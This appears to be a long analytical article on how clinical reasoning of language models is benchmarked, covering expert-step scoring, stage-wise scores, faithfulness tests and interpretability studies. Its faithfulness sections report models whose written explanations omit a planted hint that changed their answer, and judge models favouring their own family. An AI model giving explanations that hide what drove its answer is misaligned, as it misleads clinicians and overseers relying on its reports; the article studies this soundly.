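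I don't think the score supports that interpretation, because it counts only the steps that match the expert's. A false statement lowers the score only if it replaces a step the expert wanted. In one case from the preprint, a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray, and the model has to identify the bacterium responsible. Llama 3.3 70B called his white cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although it is normal. It then correctly inferred a bacterial infection and a pneumonia caught in hospital, but chose the wrong bacterium. It scored two out of three, and the false statement about the blood count did not affect the score.

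In the third step of the reference for this case, the experts call *Staphylococcus aureus* the most common cause of "early-onset" hospital pneumonia, but doctors usually reserve that term for the first four days or so in hospital, and this man had been there for a week. A model that took this into account could have reasoned better than the reference and still failed to match the step.

MedGemma's two scores are also hard to fit together. In the pneumonia case, the last expert step contains the answer. If every question had three steps and worked this way, a model would miss at least one step on every question it got wrong. MedGemma was wrong on 61.6% of the questions, so its reasoning score could not exceed

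1 − 0.616 ÷ 3 = 0.795.

Its actual score of 0.769 would leave almost no room for any other omission. There are several possible explanations:

- The questions may have more than three steps on average.
- The judge may have credited explanations that mentioned the right answer and then rejected it. It made an error of this kind with Qwen3-32B, giving credit for a line of thought that the model later abandoned.
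- MedGemma's accuracy may be too low. A program extracted the answers by searching for fixed patterns of text, so it could have missed answers in an unusual format.

Reading a few dozen of MedGemma's "wrong" answers would probably settle which it was.

The comparison with o3 is also difficult because OpenAI doesn't release the model's full reasoning, so graders could see only the reasoning included in its reply. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), a benchmark that takes doctors' reasons from published case reports, left o3 out of its reasoning comparison because of this. A model that writes out all its reasoning has more chances to match an expert's step than one that gives a short justification, and the MedThink-Bench score doesn't adjust for length.

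Some evidence suggests that resemblance to the experts' explanations helped. On BLEURT, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, MedGemma's explanations were the closest to the experts' (0.599) and o3's the furthest (0.395). But Med42-70B ranked first on BERTScore, another such measure, and the experts rated it last. Memory of the questions is a less likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues found signs that MedGemma had seen about a quarter of them, but on 200 questions without such signs, its reasoning score hardly changed, though its accuracy dropped.

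The result therefore shows that MedGemma's explanations contained more of the experts' steps than o3's did. To judge which model reasons more soundly, a grader would also have to check the statements the models added. For example, an explanation could contain ten statements, of which three match the three expert steps and four are false. It would get full marks on MedThink-Bench, though only 60% of its statements are true.

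MedCaseReasoning acknowledges the same limitation. It measures only how many of the doctors' reasons a model mentions and doesn't penalize extra ones, because a case report may leave out valid reasons. Its choice of what to grade also favors the models. Each model gets ten attempts at a case, and if any of them reaches the right diagnosis, the paper grades the reasoning from one of the successful attempts.

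Other benchmarks do assess what the model adds. MedR-Bench scores factual accuracy and efficiency as well as completeness. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested on 1,453 MedR-Bench cases often skipped critical steps. HealthBench's criteria also cover what a response should avoid, so a dangerous statement can lose marks. But HealthBench grades the advice as a whole, and a response can meet its criteria without explaining how the model reached a conclusion.

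### Different routes to the same answer

A reference usually records one expert's reasoning, or reasoning that two experts could agree on. Another doctor might solve the thyroid case by elimination. Graves' disease and overactive nodules would both take up iodine, so only thyroiditis is left. That reasoning is sound, but a strict grader would mark the second step as missing because the doctor never mentions a leak of stored hormone.

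Some departures from the reference don't deserve this defence. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compares a physician's explanation with Llama 3.3 70B's for a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swell up after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash. The physician takes this as a sign of hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein that controls swelling, and gives plasma to replace it. The model also identifies angioedema and lists plasma as a possible treatment for the hereditary form, but chooses adrenaline because plasma is not the first-line emergency treatment.

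The earlier attacks and the lack of a rash suggest that an allergy did not cause the swollen tongue. Adrenaline would be a reasonable first treatment if it had, but the question asks for the most effective treatment. A grader with a list of steps can see where the model went wrong, which a mark for the final answer would not show. But the grader needs enough medical knowledge to tell a missed inference from a different but valid line of reasoning.

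One remedy is to collect reasoning from several experts separately. The evaluator can then score the model against each valid route and keep the best result:

score = the highest share of steps matched on any one route.

The same material would let us compare models with physicians. If one physician's explanation matches only 75% of another physician's steps, a model that scores 77% can't meaningfully improve on this measure, and small differences between models near that level mean little. MedThink-Bench compares models only with each other, so we don't know the highest meaningful score on it.

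### Graders who reward good prose

Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and a grader may mistake fluency for reasoning. Models used as graders may also be biased toward text written by AI. Agha and colleagues cite work in which a judge model's preference for its own model family shifted scores on a medical chat benchmark by up to 10 points, and other work in which AI judges favoured clinical plans written by AI.

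An evaluator can test for this by planting an error in a good explanation of the thyroid case, changing only the sentence about the scan so that it says the gland is overactive. The prose is as fluent as before, so a grader who gives it the same mark isn't checking the medicine. The evaluator can also cut the good explanation down to three blunt sentences that keep every step, and this version should get the same mark as the original.

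Agha and colleagues have published a plan for a study that addresses these problems more carefully than most. As of June 2026 they had not generated any AI responses, and they expect to report results in winter 2027. Their instrument, REACT-AI, adapts a scale for assessing doctors in urgent care. It covers 13 skills in four areas: gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient, and reflecting on one's own uncertainty and biases. A grader scores each skill 1, 2 or 3 by matching the text to a written description of each level. The total score is the sum of the four area averages and ranges from 4 to 12.

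The plan is to test six models, each in a standard mode and a mode with extended reasoning. In the first phase, each model will answer five new, unpublished cases three times in each mode, which gives 180 responses. Medical students have already answered the same cases, and five experienced clinicians who haven't seen the scale will also answer them. Clinicians and judge models will grade the 180 responses without knowing who or what wrote them. If the judge models agree well enough with the clinicians, the judge models will grade another 3,600 responses to 100 further cases on their own.

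No judge grades a model from its own family, except in a separate run that measures how much it would favour its own family. A judge's agreement with the clinicians has to reach a weighted kappa of 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. The team doesn't use ordinary correlation because a judge that scored every response exactly two points higher than the clinicians did would correlate perfectly with them but never agree. The kappa threshold is fairly demanding, since clinicians grading simulated cases in a test of the original scale reached only 0.56 among themselves.

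Three features of the plan may cause trouble:

- The judges see the scale but no reference answer, because the team fears that a reference would pull scores upward. On MedThink-Bench, it was the judge without a reference that gave inflated scores. The detailed descriptions in REACT-AI may prevent this, and the comparison with clinicians should show whether they do.
- The prompt asks for reasoning in all four areas, including reflection. A model can respond with a standard paragraph about its own uncertainty, and it will be hard to tell whether it would have expressed any doubt unprompted.
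- The clinicians who wrote the cases started with seven and dropped two because they could not all agree on the ideal answer. This gives the graders a firm standard, but it also removes the cases where good doctors differ, and those may be the ones in which careful reasoning matters most.

### Asking how far a finding should move a diagnosis

The script concordance test, a format used in medical education, requires no prose, so fluency can't affect the grade. It gives the candidate a short case, a possible diagnosis or decision, and a new finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

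For the thyroid case, the diagnosis under consideration might be Graves' disease, and the new finding might be the scan with almost no iodine uptake. Experts don't always agree on such a judgement, so the test gives partial credit. Under the usual scoring rule, an answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If seven of ten experts say −2, two say −1 and one says 0, these answers earn 1, 0.29 and 0.14, and an answer of +1 earns nothing because no expert chose it.

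*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes a public set of 750 such questions from ten international sources. *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency medicine benchmark, reports that four frontier models consistently did worse than expert clinicians on these questions in an earlier study.

That directly measures whether evidence moves a model by the right amount, which the other tests measure only indirectly. The comparison with experts needs care, however, because experts also set the answer key. ER-Reason uses three physicians instead of a large panel. A physician who disagrees with the other two still earns half a mark because his own answer counts toward the key, an advantage the model doesn't have. A fair comparison would score each expert against the rest of the panel.

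The same caution applies to evidence that the format works for people. In *The validity and reliability of script concordance test in otolaryngology residency training*, the expert panel outscored trainee ear, nose and throat doctors. But some of that gap might have appeared even if the test measured only agreement with the panel. The questions were at least consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1.

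A script concordance test also can't show why a model chose −2. The model may have understood the scan, or it may only associate low uptake with "not Graves' disease". To find out which, someone still has to read an explanation or change the case.

### Scoring each stage of a case

Evaluators can also learn more about reasoning by dividing a score into parts. Merenda and colleagues sorted 150 hard questions by the type of inference they require and found that every model struggled with induction. All 50 induction questions came from a single benchmark about research abstracts, though, so the models may have struggled with that benchmark rather than with induction in general.

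More commonly, researchers divide the reasoning into the stages of a doctor's work. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in instalments and answered questions at every stage. The questions were grouped into differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings), choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment, and miscellaneous. For most questions, the model had to select every answer that applied.

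The team combined the five accuracies into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They drew each model's results as a five-sided figure, with one accuracy on each axis, and divided its area by the area for a perfect model. For five evenly spaced axes with accuracies *a* to *e*, in the order in which they are drawn, this simplifies to the average product of neighbours:

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5.

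Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. (The paper's results section says at one point that Claude 3.5 Haiku came last.)

The finding that reached the public was a different one. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. These figures can't come from the same scoring as the 0.78. A model with an accuracy of 0.2 on differential diagnosis and perfect results on everything else would score

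(0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68.

To reach 0.78, a model needs at least 0.45 on differential diagnosis even if it makes no mistakes anywhere else.

The explanation is that Rao and colleagues measure accuracy as the average proportion correct, which allows partial credit, but count every question that a model did not answer fully correctly as a failure. A list with five of the six right diagnoses, or with all six and one wrong one, therefore counts as a failure even though it earns most of the credit for accuracy.

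As with the inverted questions in the previous section, the all-or-nothing rule penalizes long lists heavily. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸). A final diagnosis is normally a single item, so the rule hardly affects it. With partial credit, the gap between the two stages shrinks to about 21 percentage points. Differential diagnosis is still the weakest stage, but "unable to provide appropriate differential diagnoses" is too strong a description of a list with one mistake.

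The combined score also does less than its creators intended. They designed it to reward balanced performance, and the study's senior author, Marc Succi, told TechTarget that an average can hide a model that does very badly in one area. These made-up models all have an average accuracy of 0.8:

| Accuracies, in the order of the axes | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.640 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.600 |
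| 1, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.616 |
| 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.648 |

A model that fails one stage completely scores only four points below a perfectly balanced one. The last two rows contain the same five accuracies in a different order, but one scores below the balanced model and the other above it, so the score depends partly on the order of the axes.

Rao and colleagues point out that their score separates models more widely than overall accuracy, which ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of that extra separation arises because the score multiplies accuracies together, which is much like squaring them, and the squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. A hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies than from either measure.

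The testing conditions may have held the models back. The team disabled web search and left reasoning off in models where it was optional. They did this to compare the basic models, which is legitimate, but the results don't show how well the same products do with reasoning on. Reasoning models still did better as a group, with an average score of 0.76 compared with 0.67 for the rest.

The grading was also less thorough than in MedThink-Bench. A single medical student matched each of the models' free-text replies to the listed options. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), praised the study's design but noted that student graders introduce some subjectivity. She added that the cases are public, so models may have trained on them, and that few others have validated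 the new score.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. That could be true, but the failure rate doesn't show it, because a model also fails if its list of diagnoses is too long. Counting the correct diagnoses left out separately from the wrong ones added would show whether models settle too early or are overcautious. The graders' records should already contain the data for this.

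## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An explanation can contain every step an expert wanted and still have had no effect on the answer. A language model writes one word at a time, and it has processed the whole question before it writes the first one. If that processing already favours option B, the model will most likely go on to argue for B, whether the preference came from the iodine scan, a memory of the question or the length of the option. In *Med-RLVR*, this was visible because the small model stated its answer before justifying it. Most models put the answer last, so the order of the text doesn't show whether the explanation produced it.

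Grading can't settle the matter, because a checklist covers what an explanation states and not why the model stated it, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. The evaluator has to change something and see what happens. Three tests of this kind measure faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning led the model to its answer:

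1. Damage the reasoning. The evaluator saves the model's reasoning on the thyroid case, deletes the step about the scan or reverses it to "the gland takes up a lot of iodine", and asks the model to continue from there. If it still answers B, it didn't need that step.
2. Plant a hint. The evaluator adds that a colleague suspects Graves' disease. If the model switches to Graves' disease and its explanation never mentions the colleague, it has left out what changed its answer.
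3. Edit the case. The evaluator changes the scan to show high uptake and reads the new reasoning as well as the new answer. If the reasoning still describes low uptake, it does not describe this patient.

One version of the first test cuts the reasoning short and asks the model for an answer immediately. *MamaReason* (2026), a clinical study, reports that Lanham and colleagues used this version in 2023. *MamaReason* itself uses a check that takes less computation, looking for the diagnosis that the saved text already states at a given point. This shows when the model writes down a diagnosis, but the model may have reached it long before then.

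### Three commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. In the first experiment, each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. They interpret this as a sign that the stated steps often don't determine the answer.

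But the experiment removes evidence from the case rather than a step from the reasoning, and the model starts over each time. In the paper's example, a baby has repeated infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large, microbe-filled cavities. The team redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections", so even a model that reasoned exactly as it claimed would give the same answer. The 10% to 12% may also include answers that would have changed without any redaction.

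The paper also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. That is true only of the rates:

| Model | Right at first | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Wrong at first | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% |

For GPT-5, 5% of 92 is about 4.6 questions and 31% of 8 is about 2.5, so the removals did more harm than good. The same holds for the other two models, and accuracy fell for all three, to 90%, 78% and 84%. (The paper's text puts Claude's fall at one point, but the eight points in its table fit the other figures.)

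The second experiment tested whether option position influenced the models' answers. The team showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B, followed by a new question. When the right answer to the new question wasn't B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. GPT-5's and Claude's scores moved by four points at most. Gemini's went from 87% to 80% when B was right and to 97% when it wasn't, the opposite of what following the pattern would produce. No explanation mentioned position, but position had hardly any influence on the answers.

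Hints had a much larger effect. When the prompt ended with a wrong hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in GPT-5's or Gemini's explanations, but found one in 51 of Claude's 100. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

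This is the study's best evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the comparison shows that the hint changed the answers. Two features of the design weaken this evidence. First, the models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers, and before replying, GPT-5 and Gemini normally reason in hidden text, where they may well have discussed the hint. Second, whoever set the question stated the hint without qualification, so following it is partly obedience. A referral letter with a wrong diagnosis would be closer to what happens in a clinic.

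In a separate part of the study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 medical posts from Reddit. The doctors rated GPT-5's accuracy 4.03 out of 5 and Claude's 3.65, while the laypeople trusted the two almost equally (3.98 and 3.91). Neither group could see how the models reached their answers, so the ratings measure how convincing and sound the text was.

### Seven kinds of misleading hint

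Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, used subtler hints and many more questions. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA and had a language model write another 1,304 from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams. Medical annotators checked the generated questions. Each question had 15 versions, one without a hint and two for each of seven kinds of hint, with the two hints of each kind pointing to different options. The hints included a user's suggestion, an appeal to clinical guidelines, a highlighted option, structured data that implied an answer, and a claim about the model's own previous reply. Seven models answered every version.

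The benchmark counts a model as misled when it did not choose the hinted option at first but does so with the hint. Its faithfulness score is then

P(reasoning acknowledges the hint | the hint misled the model).

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the condition, so a model that always resisted hints would score zero. In the paper's figure, the score is conditional. Only that reading fits the results, since QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 84% on faithfulness while resisting hints better than average.

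GPT-4o scored about ten points higher than the open models at resisting hints, but its reasoning acknowledged the hints only 20% to 30% of the time. This acknowledgement rate, called faithfulness, averaged below 10% for hints presented as structured data or as claims about a previous reply. Hints that appealed to guidelines lowered neither resistance nor faithfulness much. The previous-reply hint rarely changed an answer, so its faithfulness score is based on few cases. OpenAI's o4-mini-high has no faithfulness score because it often declined to show its reasoning.

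Ji and colleagues also report a universal trade-off between accuracy and safety, which they define as a combination of faithfulness and resistance to hints. I would not put much weight on this finding, because the correlation of −0.53 comes from only seven models and could easily be chance. The models' accuracies also all lie between 78% and 83%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests in general. They argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of what happened in the model. On multi-step, non-medical questions, much of the reasoning that hint tests had flagged as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of it in some models. Models also mentioned the hint more often when given more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

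Researchers have found that a hint can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, a colleague's suspicion of Graves' disease might lead a model to write that the scan is unreliable, and that sentence might then lead it to the wrong answer. The text would be a cause of the answer, but a doctor reading it would not learn that the doubt about the scan began with a colleague's guess. I think this omission matters for safety even where the reasoning is faithful in the narrower sense that it helped cause the answer.

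### The 72.9% decoupling rate

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest medical study of faithfulness so far. It audits 14 models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks (MedQA, MedMCQA, the medical part of MMLU, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts), using 30 kinds of edit. Seventeen of the edits change the model's reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step or altering a number. The other 13 change the question.

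The headline figure covers only question edits that change the patient's age or sex, negate a finding, or reverse a word for severity or duration. After each such edit, the team recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed word and whether the answer differed from before:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

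The Chain-Decoupling Rate is the bottom left cell:

cases with no mention of the edit and the same answer ÷ all cases with one of these edits.

This rate comes from 10,615 cases and eleven open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. It excludes the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) because the team had stored only their answer letters. The word-matching rule is crude, but a judge model that looked for the meaning of the edit gave nearly the same rate, 74.3%.

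In one case, the team changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about "acute mountain sickness" and again chose acetazolamide. The response clearly missed the change, but the answer may still be acceptable because acetazolamide has shown some benefit in the chronic form too.

The same problem affects the whole rate. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither said that the edit had clearly changed the right answer. If the original answer is still right, the model should keep it. Its only fault would then be leaving the edit out of its reasoning, which is sometimes reasonable. If the woman in the thyroid case had a severe tremor instead of a mild one, a doctor could explain the diagnosis well without mentioning the tremor.

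The 98.5% is less reliable than it sounds. Both clinicians called the answer clearly unchanged in only 60.4% of the questions, and at least one found most of the rest ambiguous. About a quarter of the sample had an irrelevant sentence added, an edit that doesn't count towards the 72.9%. One clinician also judged 27% of the edited questions invalid. The negation edit can turn "presents with chest pain" into "does not present with chest pain", which removes the patient's reason for the visit.

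The rate therefore mixes models that overlooked an edit with models that read it and correctly treated it as unimportant. A cleaner test would edit only facts the model cited in its original reasoning. If the model still writes "acute" after that fact is changed, it has misread the case, whatever its answer. Edits that change the correct answer, such as reversing the iodine scan result, would be better still.

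A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly. More than half of its answers changed without any mention of the edit, so the model was mostly unstable.

### What damaging the reasoning did

Xu and colleagues accept that a model can take account of an edit without restating it, and they support their conclusion with two further tests. In the first, they damaged the reasoning and let the model continue, and the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. In the second, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning. The median model did no worse, and Llama 3.1 8B did 12 points better.

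Although accuracy stayed stable, some answers changed. Cutting the reasoning short changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, whereas inserting a neutral sentence changed only 1%. In all seven models for which the paper gives both figures, the share of answers that changed was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the cut than with the neutral sentence. So the written reasoning did influence some answers, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better.

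The edits were also fairly mild, and none reversed a medical inference. The number edit changed a randomly chosen number by between one and seven, which might make a patient a year older or turn "Step 2" into "Step 3". A model can give the same answer after such a change and still be basing it on the written reasoning.

The team also shuffled the answer options, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. The larger models lost far less when Cocchieri and colleagues moved the correct option, and position hardly mattered for the three models in Afolabi and colleagues' study. GPT-4o mini may be unusually sensitive to the order of the options, but I would first rule out a scoring error.

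### Unnecessary reasoning is not a shortcut

Even if all these results held, they would not show that the models cheat. A model that can answer an easy question without writing anything down doesn't need its written reasoning, so damaging the text has little effect on its answer. It may have worked out the answer internally from the right evidence, as doctors do with shingles. Xu and colleagues similarly call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. They claim to have shown that the reasoning is decorative.

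Suppose a model scores 90% with written reasoning and 88% without it. Damaging the reasoning should then lower its score by about two points, because the model can fall back on whatever it does without written reasoning. Most models in the audit gained nothing from writing out their reasoning, so the result of the damage test was largely predictable. This weakens the argument that the audit's three tests agree independently.

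Harder questions would make the tests more informative. On a set where the model scores 90% with reasoning and 40% without, 50 points depend on the writing. Such a set might include drug doses that depend on weight and kidney function, or long cases in which each inference builds on the last. The evaluator would select questions that the model gets right only when it writes, confirm the gap on new runs, and then reverse a decisive step:

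- If the answer follows the reversed step, the text affects the answer.
- If the model notices the error and corrects it, it is at least reading what it wrote.
- If it leaves the error standing and still gives the right answer, the answer must have come from somewhere else.

The first result may also occur because the model defers to the altered reasoning, as it would to a hint. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that earlier tests didn't control for this. To check, an evaluator can present the same false step once as the model's own work and once as a stranger's note. If the model follows both equally, its answer shows how suggestible it is but reveals little about how it normally reasons.

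### Looking inside the model

In all these tests, researchers infer the cause of an answer from text. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for the cause directly. In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, when it reads about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her right ribs. When asked which one further symptom to check, the model suggested disturbed vision.

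The model had not written down a diagnosis, but the researchers found internal activity corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and weaker activity for gallbladder disease. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia activity, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits gallbladder disease. The unwritten diagnosis had therefore helped to produce the answer. This is good support for the point about unnecessary reasoning, since the model used a medically sensible intermediate step without writing it down. However, this is a single, hand-picked case, and the method reveals only part of the computation.

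Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, searched more systematically. They gave eleven open models thousands of hospital discharge notes, sorted by main diagnosis into 17 broad groups, such as diseases of the circulation. They found a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each group. Most of the features underlying these patterns responded to a full patient story but not to a disease name alone, so the models were not merely reacting to keywords.

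To test whether the models used these patterns, the team strengthened the correct group's pattern while a model classified a note. The probability of the right answer rose by four to eight percentage points in the five Qwen models, but by less than two in the six Gemma models. In two of the Gemma models, the rise was too small to rule out chance. When three models wrote their own diagnoses, strengthening the correct group's pattern produced one or two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, while strengthening the wrong group's pattern made the results worse.

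These effects are real, but the groups are too broad to test a particular argument. Graves' disease, toxic adenoma and toxic multinodular goitre all belong to the same group, so the pattern can't show whether a model used the iodine scan to choose between them.

Researchers can also look inside a model for a suspected shortcut. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers changed a model's clinical predictions by altering its internal information about a patient's gender. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter.

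A model can hold the right information internally and still not act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of two models on 400 triage vignettes, reports that internal methods could not correct the models' errors even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. To connect such work to the written reasoning, researchers would have to find where a model represents a single finding, such as the iodine uptake, reverse it there, and check whether the explanation and the answer change together.

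## Deciding what a fall in score proves

Most tests for shortcuts produce two scores, one on the original questions and a lower one on an altered version. The model may have lost points because it relied on a shortcut, but its answers may also vary without any alteration, or the alteration may have spoiled some questions or made them harder for anyone. An evaluator has to check these possibilities before asking whether the result still applies to current systems and to real patients.

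### Random variation

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose an evaluator paraphrases 1,000 questions and 10% of the answers change. If 4% change when the evaluator asks the original questions again, about 6 percentage points are due to the paraphrase. The true figure is probably between 4 and 8 points, but with 100 questions it could be anything from zero to 13.

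When the same questions appear in both versions, the McNemar test shows whether chance could explain a fall in accuracy. It ignores the questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Of the rest, *b* went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When *b* is larger than *c*, the p-value is

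p = 2 × P(at most c heads in b + c tosses).

DeepSeek-R1 got 63 of 68 questions right in the test by Bedi and colleagues, and 57 after they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" (NOTA). Several combinations give this net loss of six:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.210 |

(The last row is the limit, because the model had missed only five of the original questions.)

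Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05, and only the first row meets that threshold. Bedi and colleagues report a significant fall, but they don't publish the two counts or say which version of the test they used. A common approximation gives 0.034 for the second row, so whether that fall is significant could depend on the version. The other five models lost so many questions that the version makes no difference. Even in the worst case, *p* for o3-mini would be 0.013.

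The confidence intervals don't settle the question either. DeepSeek-R1's runs from 2.70% to 18.92%, which is 2/74 to 14/74. With 68 questions, the limits should be multiples of 1/68, but every limit in the table is a multiple of 1/74. The intervals therefore seem to be based on a different number of questions from the scores.

Publishing the counts takes one line. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports them for pairs of models on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. In one comparison, both models were right on 1,070 questions, only the first on 15, only the second on 162, and neither on 26. A study of edited questions could report the same four counts for each model, comparing its answers on the original and edited versions, so that readers could check the statistical test.

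A fall that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially in a small test. To claim that an edit made no difference, an evaluator should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and show that the confidence interval for the difference stays within it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) did this for shuffled answer options on 100 MedQA questions, with a margin of five points either way. Three of the four models stayed within the margin.

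### Faulty edits

Two wrong answer keys among the 68 NOTA questions could explain a third of DeepSeek-R1's fall. A reader therefore needs to know how many clinicians checked the edited questions, how often they agreed, and how many questions they threw out.

Bedi and colleagues relied on one clinician, so they could not measure agreement between reviewers, and nobody knows whether a second clinician would have kept the same 68 of the original 100 questions. They were right to compare the original and edited scores on those 68 questions only. If they had compared the edited 68 with the original 100, dropping the other 32 questions could itself have changed the score.

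Agreement also needs to be better than chance. Suppose two clinicians each accept 90% of the edited questions. If they chose at random which ones to accept, they would still agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

Teams that edit thousands of questions usually check only a sample. If the reviewers find no faults in *n* questions, the true share of faults could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a sample of 300 with no faults.

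Automatic edits can go wrong more often than researchers expect. In the main part of the study, Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations to see whether models would notice that something was missing. Of the 33 shortened messages that were audited, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered as they stood. Seven were requests for rewriting or paperwork, where caution about missing information isn't the point.

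The main result did not depend on the faulty items. Judge models rated 24% of all the audited replies as overconfident, and 21% of the replies to clinical messages that really lacked information. Reporting both figures is useful because it shows how much the faulty items changed the score. The audit's weakness is that Afrasyab carried it out alone.

The choice of grader mattered more. The four judge models credited 66% to 84% of 50 replies with suitable caution, while two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70%. When replies are in free text, changing the grader can therefore move a score as much as many of the edits described earlier.

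### Harder questions

Even if the noise is small and the edited questions are sound, the edit may have made them harder, in which case a system that reasons well would also lose marks. There are two ways to check whether the edit did this.

One is a control edit, which should make a question harder to the same degree but leave the suspected shortcut in place. Cai and colleagues used a simple one when they replaced their irrelevant sentences with blank space of the same length. The effect of interest is then

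fall after the test edit − fall after the control edit.

If a model loses 18 points when "none of the above" replaces the correct option and 5 when it replaces a distractor, the presence of the new option could account for 5 of the 18 points, but the other 13 need another explanation.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) comes close to this design. It added "None of the above" to 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which did not list the right diagnosis. Three of the models chose the new option at least once in those 18:

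| Model | Chose it when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 (22%) | 0 of 52 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 (17%) | 2 of 52 (4%) |
| Laya | 9 of 18 (50%) | 32 of 52 (62%) |

Laya had the highest score in the first column, but this doesn't show that it can detect a missing diagnosis, because it chose "None of the above" slightly more often when the diagnosis was there. GPT-6 Luna can tell the two situations apart, since it never rejected a list that contained the answer, but it has a high threshold for choosing "None of the above". The numbers are small, however.

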